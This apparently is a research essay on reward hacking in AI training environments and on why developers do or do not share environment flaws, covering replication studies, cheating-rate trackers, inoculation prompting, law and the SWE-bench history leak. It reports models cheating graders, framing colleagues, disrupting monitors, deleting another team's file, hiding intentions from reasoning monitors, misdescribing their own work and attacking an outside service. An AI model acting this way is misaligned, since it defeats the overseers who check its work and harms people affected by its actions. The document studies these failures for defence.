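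The model still behaved well when a test had no obvious grader and misconduct could not earn a high score. The researchers found no sign that it wanted to preserve itself or sabotage research, or that it cared about reward beyond the current attempt. They also found it very hard to tell that anything was wrong with the model, because it behaved well in ordinary tests. The before-and-after comparison does not by itself separate the effect of cheating from the effect of a lot of extra training, and a normal run would mix hackable environments with sound ones. Anthropic concludes only that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for the real security incidents of 2026.

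### Attempts to reproduce the effect

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, repeated the 2025 experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports results for four models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The team used competitive programming problems with three built-in exploits. Some models received a prompt that described the exploits and prohibited their use. Others had trained on about 70,000 invented documents. For comparison, the team ran the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled.

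All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models failed to. Misconduct rose mainly on two tests, one of whether the model would frame a colleague and one of whether it would disrupt a monitor. These are the rates for some of the worst runs:

| Model and source of its knowledge | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
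|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 15% | 15% |

The rates on the other two tests in these runs stayed below 8%. Cheating isn't the only cause of the higher rates, because Olmo 7B drifted slightly toward misconduct even when the exploits were disabled, and the documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B worse before any reinforcement learning. When the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B's average misconduct score fell significantly. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models or a greater variety of exploits might produce a more consistent effect.

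A June 2026 experiment tested the idea about variety and found the opposite. Its researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of hackable coding environments without telling them about any exploits. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated more in unfamiliar environments. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. Yet this training added almost no misconduct on the same six tests Anthropic had used. Both models could become broadly misaligned, since fine-tuning them on examples had that effect. The researchers think reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks without changing their general character, though they say their training may have been too weak to do more.

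In both the June and August results, the models pursued reward where they could see how to get it and behaved well elsewhere, but they differed in how far they would go. For the second premise, it is therefore reasonable to expect cheating to spread to other tasks with a visible score. Severe misconduct is possible, at least in a large model trained on many flawed environments, but researchers have not been able to produce it reliably. Failed attempts to produce it are less likely to be published, so the literature may overstate how often it happens.

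Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents is another reason for caution. The company looked for the origin of one fault, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems under attack were real. It found examples in records from reinforcement learning, but these did not become more frequent during training, and the company could not identify a single cause.

### Whether newer models still cheat

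If developers already know how to stop their models cheating, a flaw in somebody else's environment matters less. Some models now have very low cheating rates. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, cheated in 8.0%. Two other closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9% and 62.8%.

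These scores cover more than tricking a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was using. Low scores on ordinary tasks also do not guarantee good behaviour on harder or more adversarial ones. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

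A model may also cheat less because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. Telling the model, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in a public Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that was not designed as a trap. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

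Even if the low scores are accurate, the large differences between developers support the case for sharing, because a developer whose models cheat in half of their runs has more to gain from a warning than one whose models almost never cheat. However, the scores do not measure how much of the difference comes from cleaner environments.

### Inoculation prompting as an alternative

Inoculation prompting might limit the wider harm without any exchange between companies. During training, the developer tells the model that the exploit is allowed. In the spreadsheet task, the instruction might say that the model may use any figure the program displays. The reward still reinforces copying, but because the model has permission, there is less reason for the habit to spread to other kinds of misconduct. The developer removes the permission when it releases the model. A general statement that cheating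 is acceptable during training could cover flaws the developer has not found, which makes inoculation prompting a serious alternative to warnings.

Rogero reports that inoculation prompting worked better than training on human ratings in the 2025 Anthropic experiment. But MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one protection among several, and nobody fully understands why it works. AISI's version gave a less clear result. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times with different statements about cheating, and the model learned to cheat every time. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor. The June 2026 researchers tried the reverse, telling a model in very strong terms that cheating was unacceptable while still rewarding it for cheating. If disobedience corrupted the model, its misconduct scores should have risen, but they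 barely changed.

The wording of the permission also matters. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code. Prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all of the wider misalignment, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well. The suppressed behaviour was also fairly easy to bring back, and even the instruction "You write secure code" could do it.

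*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that prompts that made an untrained model misbehave more also tended to protect better when used in training. The correlation was 0.57 for reward hacking with the Mixtral model and between 0.57 and 0.90 in three other settings. A developer can therefore choose a good prompt by trying several on the exploit it is worried about. To do that, it has to know what the exploit is, so a warning would help inoculation work.

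Misconduct can also return when a later prompt resembles the one from training, an effect that Dubiński and colleagues have called conditional misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured it in models that had learned an invented word marking the situations where bad behaviour was allowed. The researchers then tested the models with ordinary English words in place of the invented one:

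| Cue in the prompt | Misalignment score, tests similar to training | Misalignment score, other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| "Sandbox" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "Simulation" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| "Quarantine" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Someone who deploys a coding agent could easily mention a sandbox in its instructions, so these cues are not unusual. Telling the model that it was *not* in the marked situation often brought the behaviour back too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In two sizes of Qwen2.5 model, prompts were best at reviving a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had been in during training. The wording of the prompts predicted this less well. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours, but it suggests that inoculation makes a behaviour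 less likely by default without removing it.

Inoculation also does not make a flawed task teach the intended skill. A model that has permission to copy the revenue figure still does not learn to add up the revenue. Inoculation is useful against undiscovered flaws, but once someone knows about a flaw, repairing it is better.

### Whether others would find it in time

A developer that finds a flaw during training may already have reinforced the exploit many times, starting with the first lucky attempt. To prevent this, the developer needs to learn of the flaw before training starts or shortly after, but developers have missed serious problems for much longer. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. The models first used it to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed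 in July 2026.

Searching records afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for the kind of incident described above and found three. That search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, so Anthropic did not find the fourth until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other cases as severe. A large developer can search at this scale, but Anthropic did so only after it knew what to look for, and a warning would give other developers that information.

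Audits of the same benchmark can differ greatly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. When given no instructions about cheating, the models cheated in 37.1% of their passes. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, not only passes, and the three audits covered different runs, which makes the contrast less stark. Still, a developer relying on either earlier figure could easily have decided that the benchmark needed no further checks.

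Models can also make their cheating harder to notice. In AISI's experiments, some models wrote out an honest-looking attempt at the problem and then submitted an exploit, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed. This happened more often when training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, although Golechha and colleagues ran too few comparisons to be sure of the cause. Anthropic found that its new monitors of model reasoning would have missed the most serious of its four incidents, because they classified the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. When graders flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, peralice at first took the flags for false alarms, but a closer look showed that the model had described its solutions inaccurately.

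A warning adds little when a flaw makes scores jump to 100%, because several developers will quickly notice it. But auditing can replace warnings only if every affected developer finds the flaw. If the two other spreadsheet buyers each independently had a 90% chance of finding the leak in time, there would still be a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance that at least one missed it. Developers that use similar auditing tools would tend to miss the same flaws, so one that finds a flaw by luck or by an unusual method has the most useful information to share.

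### Whether a warning leads to a working repair

Repairs usually stop the exploit they target, though models often find another route, and careless repairs can break a task. The recipient of a warning has to change the environment itself, because telling the model not to cheat is not enough. Kouremetis tested two prompts that did this, the harsher of which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a prompt made cheating more common. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test.

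Penalising suspicious reasoning is risky for a different reason. Rogero cites research in which developers made a monitor of the model's reasoning part of the reward, and models learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. A real repair can also be too narrow. After the crash, OpenAI removed the models' administrator access, fixed the weaknesses they had used and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. A useful warning therefore explains the underlying design fault as well as the particular exploit.

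Warnings could backfire if they end up in training data. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on the documents. In AISI's experiment, models trained on the invented documents mentioned the three exploits in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. One bug report is very different from 70,000 documents on three exploits, and Hu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. But the risk is a reason to send working exploits privately to people who can fix the flaws, and to keep the exploits out of future training data.

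### Whether repairs can keep up

A broader objection is that there are too many exploits to fix one at a time. A grader only approximates what a task's author wanted, and training reinforces whatever scores highest, including exploits. Longer tasks and more tools give a model more actions to try, and more computing power lets it try more of them. This search gets stronger every year, and engineers who close exploits by hand have to keep up with it. If they can't, sharing reports would only delay the problem a little.

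This argument is persuasive about the very long run but less so about the next few years, because some of the worst failures so far had simple causes. OpenAI's July incident, in which its models attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test, apparently began with an impossible task. The files the models needed were missing from their container, and the models had no way to report this. The people in charge did not notice what the models were doing, even though the models discussed it fairly openly. A basic check for missing files would have helped, as would a warning from anyone who had seen the same problem.

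Some alternatives to manual repair would also work better with shared reports. One is a grader that keeps an archive of past exploits and writes new tests based on them, so that a model would have to invent a new exploit. The archive would grow faster if several developers contributed. Another is to let a model appeal when it thinks a task is impossible or a grader is wrong, provided it submits evidence that a separate checker can confirm. A successful appeal would contain most of what a vendor needs to fix the problem, and the developer could pass it on. Both ideas still depend on a checker that a sufficiently capable model might fool.

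### The flaws that most deserve a warning

The case for warning others is strongest for a defect in a popular harness or public collection that lets a model tamper with its own grading. Many developers use the software, and a single change to its design can protect every task. Evidence of wider harm is also most direct here, because the 2025 Anthropic experiment and AISI's replication both rewarded models for this kind of cheating.

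The case for a warning is less clear when the environment leaks answers, as the spreadsheet's error message does. Such leaks are easy to fix, and easy to miss because the submitted answer is correct. But a model that copies a figure the program has shown it may have no reason to think anyone would object. If permission protects a model as inoculation is supposed to, the leak may do little damage to the model's behaviour elsewhere. The main harm is then wasted training, and a warning is most worthwhile when the leak affects many tasks.

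The case for warning others is weak when the flaw is a lenient test in a single exclusive task, because the task may have no other users. It is even weaker when a model has memorized answers from earlier training, as with the cricket results, because each developer's model has memorized different things and repairing the software would not remove those answers from the model.

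## Why a company that finds a flaw may keep quiet

A company that finds a flaw may keep quiet, even when a warning would help others, because of a contract, rivalry, worries about competition law or not knowing whom to tell. It may also never consider giving a warning. An engineer who fixes the spreadsheet's leaking error message and goes back to work has no particular reason to think about the vendor's other customers.

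The evidence for these obstacles is uneven. Statutes and agency statements are public, so anyone can check the legal risk. The market remains "largely behind closed doors", as Barber and Denain put it, and vendors and developers rarely publish their contracts. Claims about what those contracts forbid are therefore inferences from the terms companies publish for other products, and claims about the competitive motive are inferences from how developers guard other information about their training.

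### What a confidentiality clause allows

Anthropic's published terms for businesses that use Claude contain a common kind of confidentiality clause. Each side may use the other's confidential information only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the agreement, and may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it. Information is confidential if a party labels it confidential or if the recipient would reasonably understand that it is.

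Suppose the spreadsheet vendor's contract has the same clause. The developer can describe the leaking message to the vendor, because the information is the vendor's own, but not to another customer, which is not the developer's employee, agent or adviser. This restriction probably applies even though the other customer owns the same product and could see the message on its own screen.

Confidentiality clauses like this usually exclude information that is already public or that the recipient worked out independently. A developer could argue that it discovered the flaw itself and that the vendor never disclosed it. That argument is risky for a defect in the vendor's code, because describing the defect also describes the code. It is much safer for a general lesson such as "Check whether your error messages contain the stored answer", which identifies no product and would help anyone who builds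 office tasks. Collections that anyone can download normally have no such clause, so confidentiality mainly restricts the sharing of flaws in environments that developers buy.

The clause also restricts what the vendor can do with a report. If the developer includes its training results and marks the report confidential, the vendor may use it only for work under that developer's contract. On a strict reading, the vendor could not forward the report to the other two buyers, and might not even be free to use it to repair their copies. The developer could solve this with one sentence of permission, if someone thinks to add it.

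### What a report gives away

Developers have gone to some trouble to hide what they train on. Scale AI was one of the largest data suppliers, earning more than $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta took over much of the company, several other developers mostly stopped buying from it because, according to Kourabi and Patel, they did not want Meta to see which data they were most eager to get.

A careless report of the spreadsheet leak might include the training step at which 37 of 128 attempts copied the figure, and the rise in the pass rate from 6% to 29%. A rival would learn that the developer trains on office work, how many attempts it makes per task, how capable the model was at the start and how fast it improves. A careful report needs only the name of the cell, a wrong number to enter and the text that then appears. The vendor would learn nothing new about its customer from this, but a rival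 would still learn that the sender owns the product.

Other flaws are harder to describe briefly. If an exploit depends on tools in the developer's harness, the vendor may be unable to reproduce it without learning about the harness. An exploit that takes a model forty careful steps also shows how capable that model is. The developer may want to keep such a report from everyone, including a vendor that sells to the developer's competitors.

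### The vendor's position

A buyer can report a flaw to the vendor without breaching confidence, and the vendor knows who else bought the product. Whether it must warn them depends on contracts that outsiders have not seen. In ordinary software sales, a warranty or support agreement may require the seller to fix a defect but not to explain it. The vendor probably also has to keep each customer's purchases secret, so it could tell the second buyer about the error message but not that the first buyer found it.

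A vendor also has commercial reasons to say little. A start-up with three customers of equal size would lose a third of its revenue if one left. Buyers care most about soundness, so a vendor would be embarrassed to tell them that a whole product leaked its answers.

Suppose a customer has a 5% chance of leaving if the vendor discloses a flaw, and a 30% chance if the customer discovers that the vendor concealed it. Concealment is then less likely to lose the customer as long as the chance of discovery is below 5/30, or about 17%. Confidentiality clauses keep that chance low by preventing customers from telling each other about flaws they find.

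The vendor could also repair the message quietly in its next release. This protects later training but leaves the other buyers unaware that their saved records contain copied answers. The vendor may not know which buyers have such records. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers divided their use between reinforcement learning and producing example solutions, the founder thought it "would be pretty hard to answer".

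### A repeated game between two developers

Two rival developers can both gain by exchanging reports of flaws if they expect to keep doing so. Suppose each finds one flaw per round that the other also has. Reporting it takes the finder 1 unit of effort and saves the other 5. If both report, each gains 5 − 1 = 4 per round. If one keeps quiet, it gains 5 in that round, but the other then stops reporting for good.

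The outcome depends on how much a developer values the next round compared with the present one. Call this weight w. It is a number between 0 and 1 that combines the developer's patience with the chance that the exchange will continue. Permanent reporting is worth

4 + 4w + 4w² + … = 4 / (1 − w)

and silence is worth 5. Reporting is at least as good when 4 / (1 − w) ≥ 5, which means w ≥ 0.2. Even a rather impatient developer would report.

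Rivalry changes this a great deal. If the other side's gain also costs the finder 3, perhaps through lost customers, then mutual reporting yields only 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 per round. The condition becomes 1 / (1 − w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 0.8. In general,

w ≥ (effort of reporting + loss from the rival's gain) / benefit of receiving a report

If the loss from the rival's gain reaches 4, the right-hand side is 1 and no realistic amount of patience is enough.

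Both thresholds assume that each developer notices at once when the other keeps quiet. In practice, a developer that reports nothing may have found nothing. To catch the silent finder of the spreadsheet leak, another buyer would have to discover the leak itself, learn that the first developer had trained on the same product, and show that it had noticed the problem. If k is the finder's total cost of reporting (1 without rivalry, 4 with it) and d is the chance that the other side detects a silence, the condition becomes

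w ≥ k / (k + (5 − k) × d)

| Chance of noticing a silence | Threshold without rivalry | Threshold with rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.98 |

If a company that hid a flaw had a 10% chance of being caught, rivals would have to value the next round almost as much as the current one to keep sharing. Strict retaliation also becomes dangerous, because it punishes honest partners who happened to find nothing.

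Unequal skill at finding flaws has an effect similar to that of rivalry. If one developer finds four flaws for each one its partner finds, it gives up 4 and gains 5 per round, so its threshold is 0.8 even when the partner's gains do it no harm. If it finds five or more, it no longer benefits from the exchange. The developers with the best auditing teams therefore gain the least from trading, even though they have the most flaws to share.

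The ratio of a report's benefit to its cost depends on how many tasks the flaw spoils. Suppose a report takes $2,000 of staff time and the recipient would otherwise have missed the flaw. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, the threshold without rivalry is 2,000/2,400, or 0.83, for a flaw in one task and about 0.003 for a flaw in 300 tasks. Developers should therefore be much more willing to exchange reports of broad flaws, unless the rival's larger saving also harms them more.

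The size of that harm is the least certain number in the model. There is some evidence that competition affects developers' safety decisions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the statement concerned the pace of research. Slowing down is a far greater sacrifice for a developer than sending a defect report, so the statement is weak evidence that a developer would let a rival train on a broken spreadsheet.

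### When an exchange between rivals breaks competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Exchanging information can fall under either law if it helps rivals predict one another's behaviour and compete less. For example, two developers that tell each other their prices for the next quarter can both raise them with less fear of losing customers.

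American courts judge most information exchanges under the "rule of reason", which weighs an exchange's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. EU law can be stricter. An exchange about future prices or quantities may be unlawful without proof that it had any effect, and one company's disclosure to a rival can be enough to break the law. Plans for future products can also be sensitive. EU law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that consumers share and restrict competition no more than necessary.

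Reporting a technical defect affects competition differently from exchanging prices or output plans. A developer that learns about the leaking message can train a better model, which gives customers a stronger competitor to choose from, and it remains free to decide what to charge and when to release the model. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, have accepted similar reasoning for computer security. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they have indicated that properly structured exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to be an antitrust problem.

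Some things developers might add to the report would restrain competition, though the description of the error message does not. Developers could reveal what they paid for the environment or when they plan to release the model they are training in it. They could also agree to boycott the vendor until it lowers its prices, or to delay training until it repairs the product.

A safety motive would not necessarily excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as protecting public safety. One antitrust expert cites the case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which asked a panel whether AI companies need special protection to coordinate a slower release of new capabilities. The expert cautioned that agencies and courts should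 not accept less competition in exchange for more safety. A company that reports only a defect does not ask them to make that trade-off.

Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption for AI safety cooperation, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One panelist thought a standard-setting organisation could work under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The panel was considering agreements to slow down, which carry much more legal risk than defect reports, so its confidence in existing law should apply even more strongly to those reports.

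### Why lawyers may still hesitate

The FTC and the Justice Department have withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines, issued in 2000, included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies considered low-risk. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, including on information and data sharing. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company that wants an answer sooner can request a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC.

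A recent lawsuit gives lawyers another reason for caution. Huamani reports that on 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a proposed class action. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for cooperation and the heads of the other three responded favourably. The plaintiffs object to an agreement among rivals that would make subscriptions less valuable, not to a company slowing down by itself.

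Officials in Washington have also been suspicious of the companies' requests for protection. The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument about an exemption suggests.

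None of these disputes is about technical defects, and the legal risk of a well-written defect report looks low. But a legal department may still insist on reading every message to a rival. In the repeated game, if legal review raises the cost of a report from 1 to 3, the threshold without rivalry rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Even a small legal risk can therefore discourage reporting if lawyers must review each report.

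### Whether the US cyber-threat law would help

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain security information. As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December, and Congress let it lapse briefly in 2025. A lapse does not necessarily prevent companies from sharing, but exchanges made during it lose the Act's protections, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. A security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned.

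Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A reporting arrangement that depended on the Act could therefore lose its legal basis at short notice.

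The Act would also not cover many environment flaws. Its antitrust exemption, set out in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, applies when companies exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" to protect an information system. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) counts a security vulnerability as an indicator, and defines one as any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help defeat a security control, meaning a safeguard against an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its information.

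The spreadsheet's error message defeats no safeguard, since the model has permission to enter numbers. One could argue that the designers wanted to keep the answer confidential, but they put no control in the way. Applied to other flaws, the definitions suggest this division:

| Flaw | Safeguard it defeats | Does the Act cover a report? |
|---|---|---|
| An error message reveals the answer | None | Probably not |
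| A weak test accepts a wrong program | None | Probably not |
| The model plants a file that rewrites its test results | Perhaps the separation between model and grader | Arguable |
| The model leaves its sandbox and reads another session's answers | The sandbox and the server's access rules | Probably |

The Act covers flaws that a security team would recognise, but not the ordinary leaks and weak graders that audits often find. It also excludes exchanges of prices, customer lists and plans for future competition.

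Even where the Act applies, it is unlikely to override a confidentiality agreement. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* bars lawsuits against companies for sharing that follows the Act's rules, but another provision preserves existing contracts and trade-secret rights. The Act also doesn't entitle a company that shares information to receive similar information in return. A US exemption does not protect a developer from Article 101 in Europe.

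### Finding the other users

A developer that has permission to warn others still needs to know which of them have the flawed environment. Suppose nine other developers might have bought the vendor's spreadsheet environment, and two of them did. A message to one chosen at random has a 22% chance of reaching an affected company. Messaging all nine would reach both, but would also describe the vendor's product to seven companies that never bought it. Asking each company first whether it has the product would reveal that the sender probably does.

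A warning sent to the right company may still not reach the right person. Kourabi and Patel describe Google DeepMind's purchasing as decentralised, with researchers in different teams choosing their own environments. A warning could therefore reach a team that has never heard of the spreadsheet environment while another team trains on it. They believe Anthropic, by contrast, has built a platform for dealing with its vendors, which should make it easier to check what the company owns.

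The vendor can avoid most of this guesswork by forwarding the report itself. That fails if the vendor no longer exists, a real possibility among start-ups this young, or if it does not know where its code has gone, for instance because another company bought the application and built its own tasks on top. The maintainer of a public collection is usually easy to find, but nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded the collection, and repairing the original does not fix copies that developers have already made.

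The market's secrecy makes it fairly safe to infer that a company that finds a flaw usually cannot identify the other buyers. Researchers who move between companies may know more than the contracts suggest, but they have their own confidentiality duties.

### Reasons to report anyway

Telling the vendor is often in the finder's own interest, because a developer that repairs only its own copy may have to repeat the work each time the vendor releases a new version. If a report takes one unit of work and saves the finder two in later repairs, the finder gains one unit even if nobody ever returns the favour. Under an exclusive contract, for which buyers pay several times the ordinary price, the finder has little reason to keep quiet because no rival receives the same product. If rivals do own it and the finder loses the equivalent of three units when they benefit from the fix, the finder ends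 up two units worse off and may prefer to keep its repair private.

Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic is often a new environment company's first customer and sometimes advises it on how to build the product. Given this kind of help, buyers probably tell vendors about at least some leaks. It is less likely that vendors then tell their other customers.

A vendor might take that step if it expected honesty to improve its reputation. In the earlier example, if a notice with a finished repair drives away only 2% of customers instead of 5%, concealment benefits the vendor only while the chance of discovery is below 2/30, or about 7%. Buyers could make concealment even less attractive by asking in their contracts for notice of every serious defect. A start-up with three customers can hardly afford to refuse one of them.

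Developers also share a reputation to some extent. If a rival's model learns to cheat and then causes a serious incident, customers and regulators may lose confidence in the whole industry. Suppose a warning spares the finder 3 units of such damage. That offsets the 3 units it loses through the rival's gain, so the threshold falls from 0.8 back to 0.2. If the warning spares it more than 4 units, reporting is worthwhile even if the finder gets nothing in return. However, the incident might instead benefit the finder by driving the rival's customers to it. The finder has more reason to report when outsiders would blame the technology rather than one company.

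Leading developers do cooperate when they see a common interest. In September 2026 OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also exchange some safety information under an agreement. These examples suggest that rivalry and competition law do not prevent all contact, though they do not show that developers exchange environment flaws.

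A larger group can make reciprocity easier. Suppose four developers own the same environments and each report reaches the other three. A member still loses 1 by writing a report, but it gains 15 from the three reports it receives. Without rivalry, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 1/15, or about 0.07. If the finder loses 3 for each rival that gains, its total loss is 1 + 9 = 10, and the threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67, compared with 0.8 for a pair. With rivalry, the threshold stays above 0.6 however large the group becomes. These figures assume that every flaw affects every member and that the others quickly notice and exclude a member that stays silent. With more members, it is harder to tell who has found a flaw and said nothing.

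## Warnings that have been passed on

Despite these obstacles, people have reported environment flaws and got some of them fixed. Nearly all the documented cases concern benchmarks, which are environments for testing models, or the open software that runs them. These cases matter for training too, because developers build training tasks by the same methods and often with the same tools.

### The later history in SWE-bench

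SWE-bench's setup script returned each project's files to their state before the bug fix and removed the link to the online original. But it left the later versions in the stored history, where a model could look up the fix.

Epoch AI described this risk about two months before the public report. One of its engineers had rebuilt 2,290 of the benchmark's containers to use a tenth of the disk space. In a side note to the announcement, the engineer asked whether the containers should include the history and named two ways a model might reach later versions. The engineer thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but could become one. The new containers kept the history because Epoch AI wanted them to match the originals exactly. Anyone who adopted them also got the flaw, and the only warning was the side note in the announcement.

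*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) credits the public report to the GitHub user jacobkahn, who opened an issue in 2025. The benchmark's maintainers replied in public. They had written code to remove the later history and believed it was enough, and they were rolling out corrected containers while outsiders were still debating the report. They thought the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs.

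Outsiders could check for themselves, because SWE-bench publishes the logs of runs submitted to its leaderboard. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, gives this as an example of why evaluators should share their records in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025). The public report of the flaw gave CAISI something specific to look for, and it searched its own logs. In some runs, Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes to a project, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on.

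News of the flaw spread much faster than the fix. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 GitHub issue about IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers had claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading the history. In May 2026 the AI developer Poolside reported that all four coding benchmarks it used were still open to cheating through leaked history or web searches (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues (2026), *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*). Poolside removed the history from its own copies, then sent bug reports and proposed code changes to the benchmarks' official repositories. Abadji and colleagues do not say whether the maintainers accepted them. This is a rare documented case of a developer that trains on public coding tasks passing on both a flaw and its fix.

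The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, found the same problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark released by Scale AI. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS collected examples of the cheating, contributed fixes to the Harbor evaluation framework and published a corrected copy of the tasks. It warned that Harbor's official containers might remain unpatched. CAIS also acknowledges that its fix may be incomplete, because the fix moves the original history to a hidden folder until grading, and a model that searches the whole file system might still find it.

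Other organisations repaired only their own copies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing all later history before each run. The code-editor company Cursor deletes the history, restores it for grading, and blocks network access except to approved sources of software packages. It then published the difference between scores in its stricter harness and in the standard one. At least four organisations therefore made similar repairs separately. About a year after the first public report, Zarov and colleagues found the same flaw in public collections that developers use for training. A report to one benchmark's maintainers evidently does not reach everyone who builds tasks in the same way.

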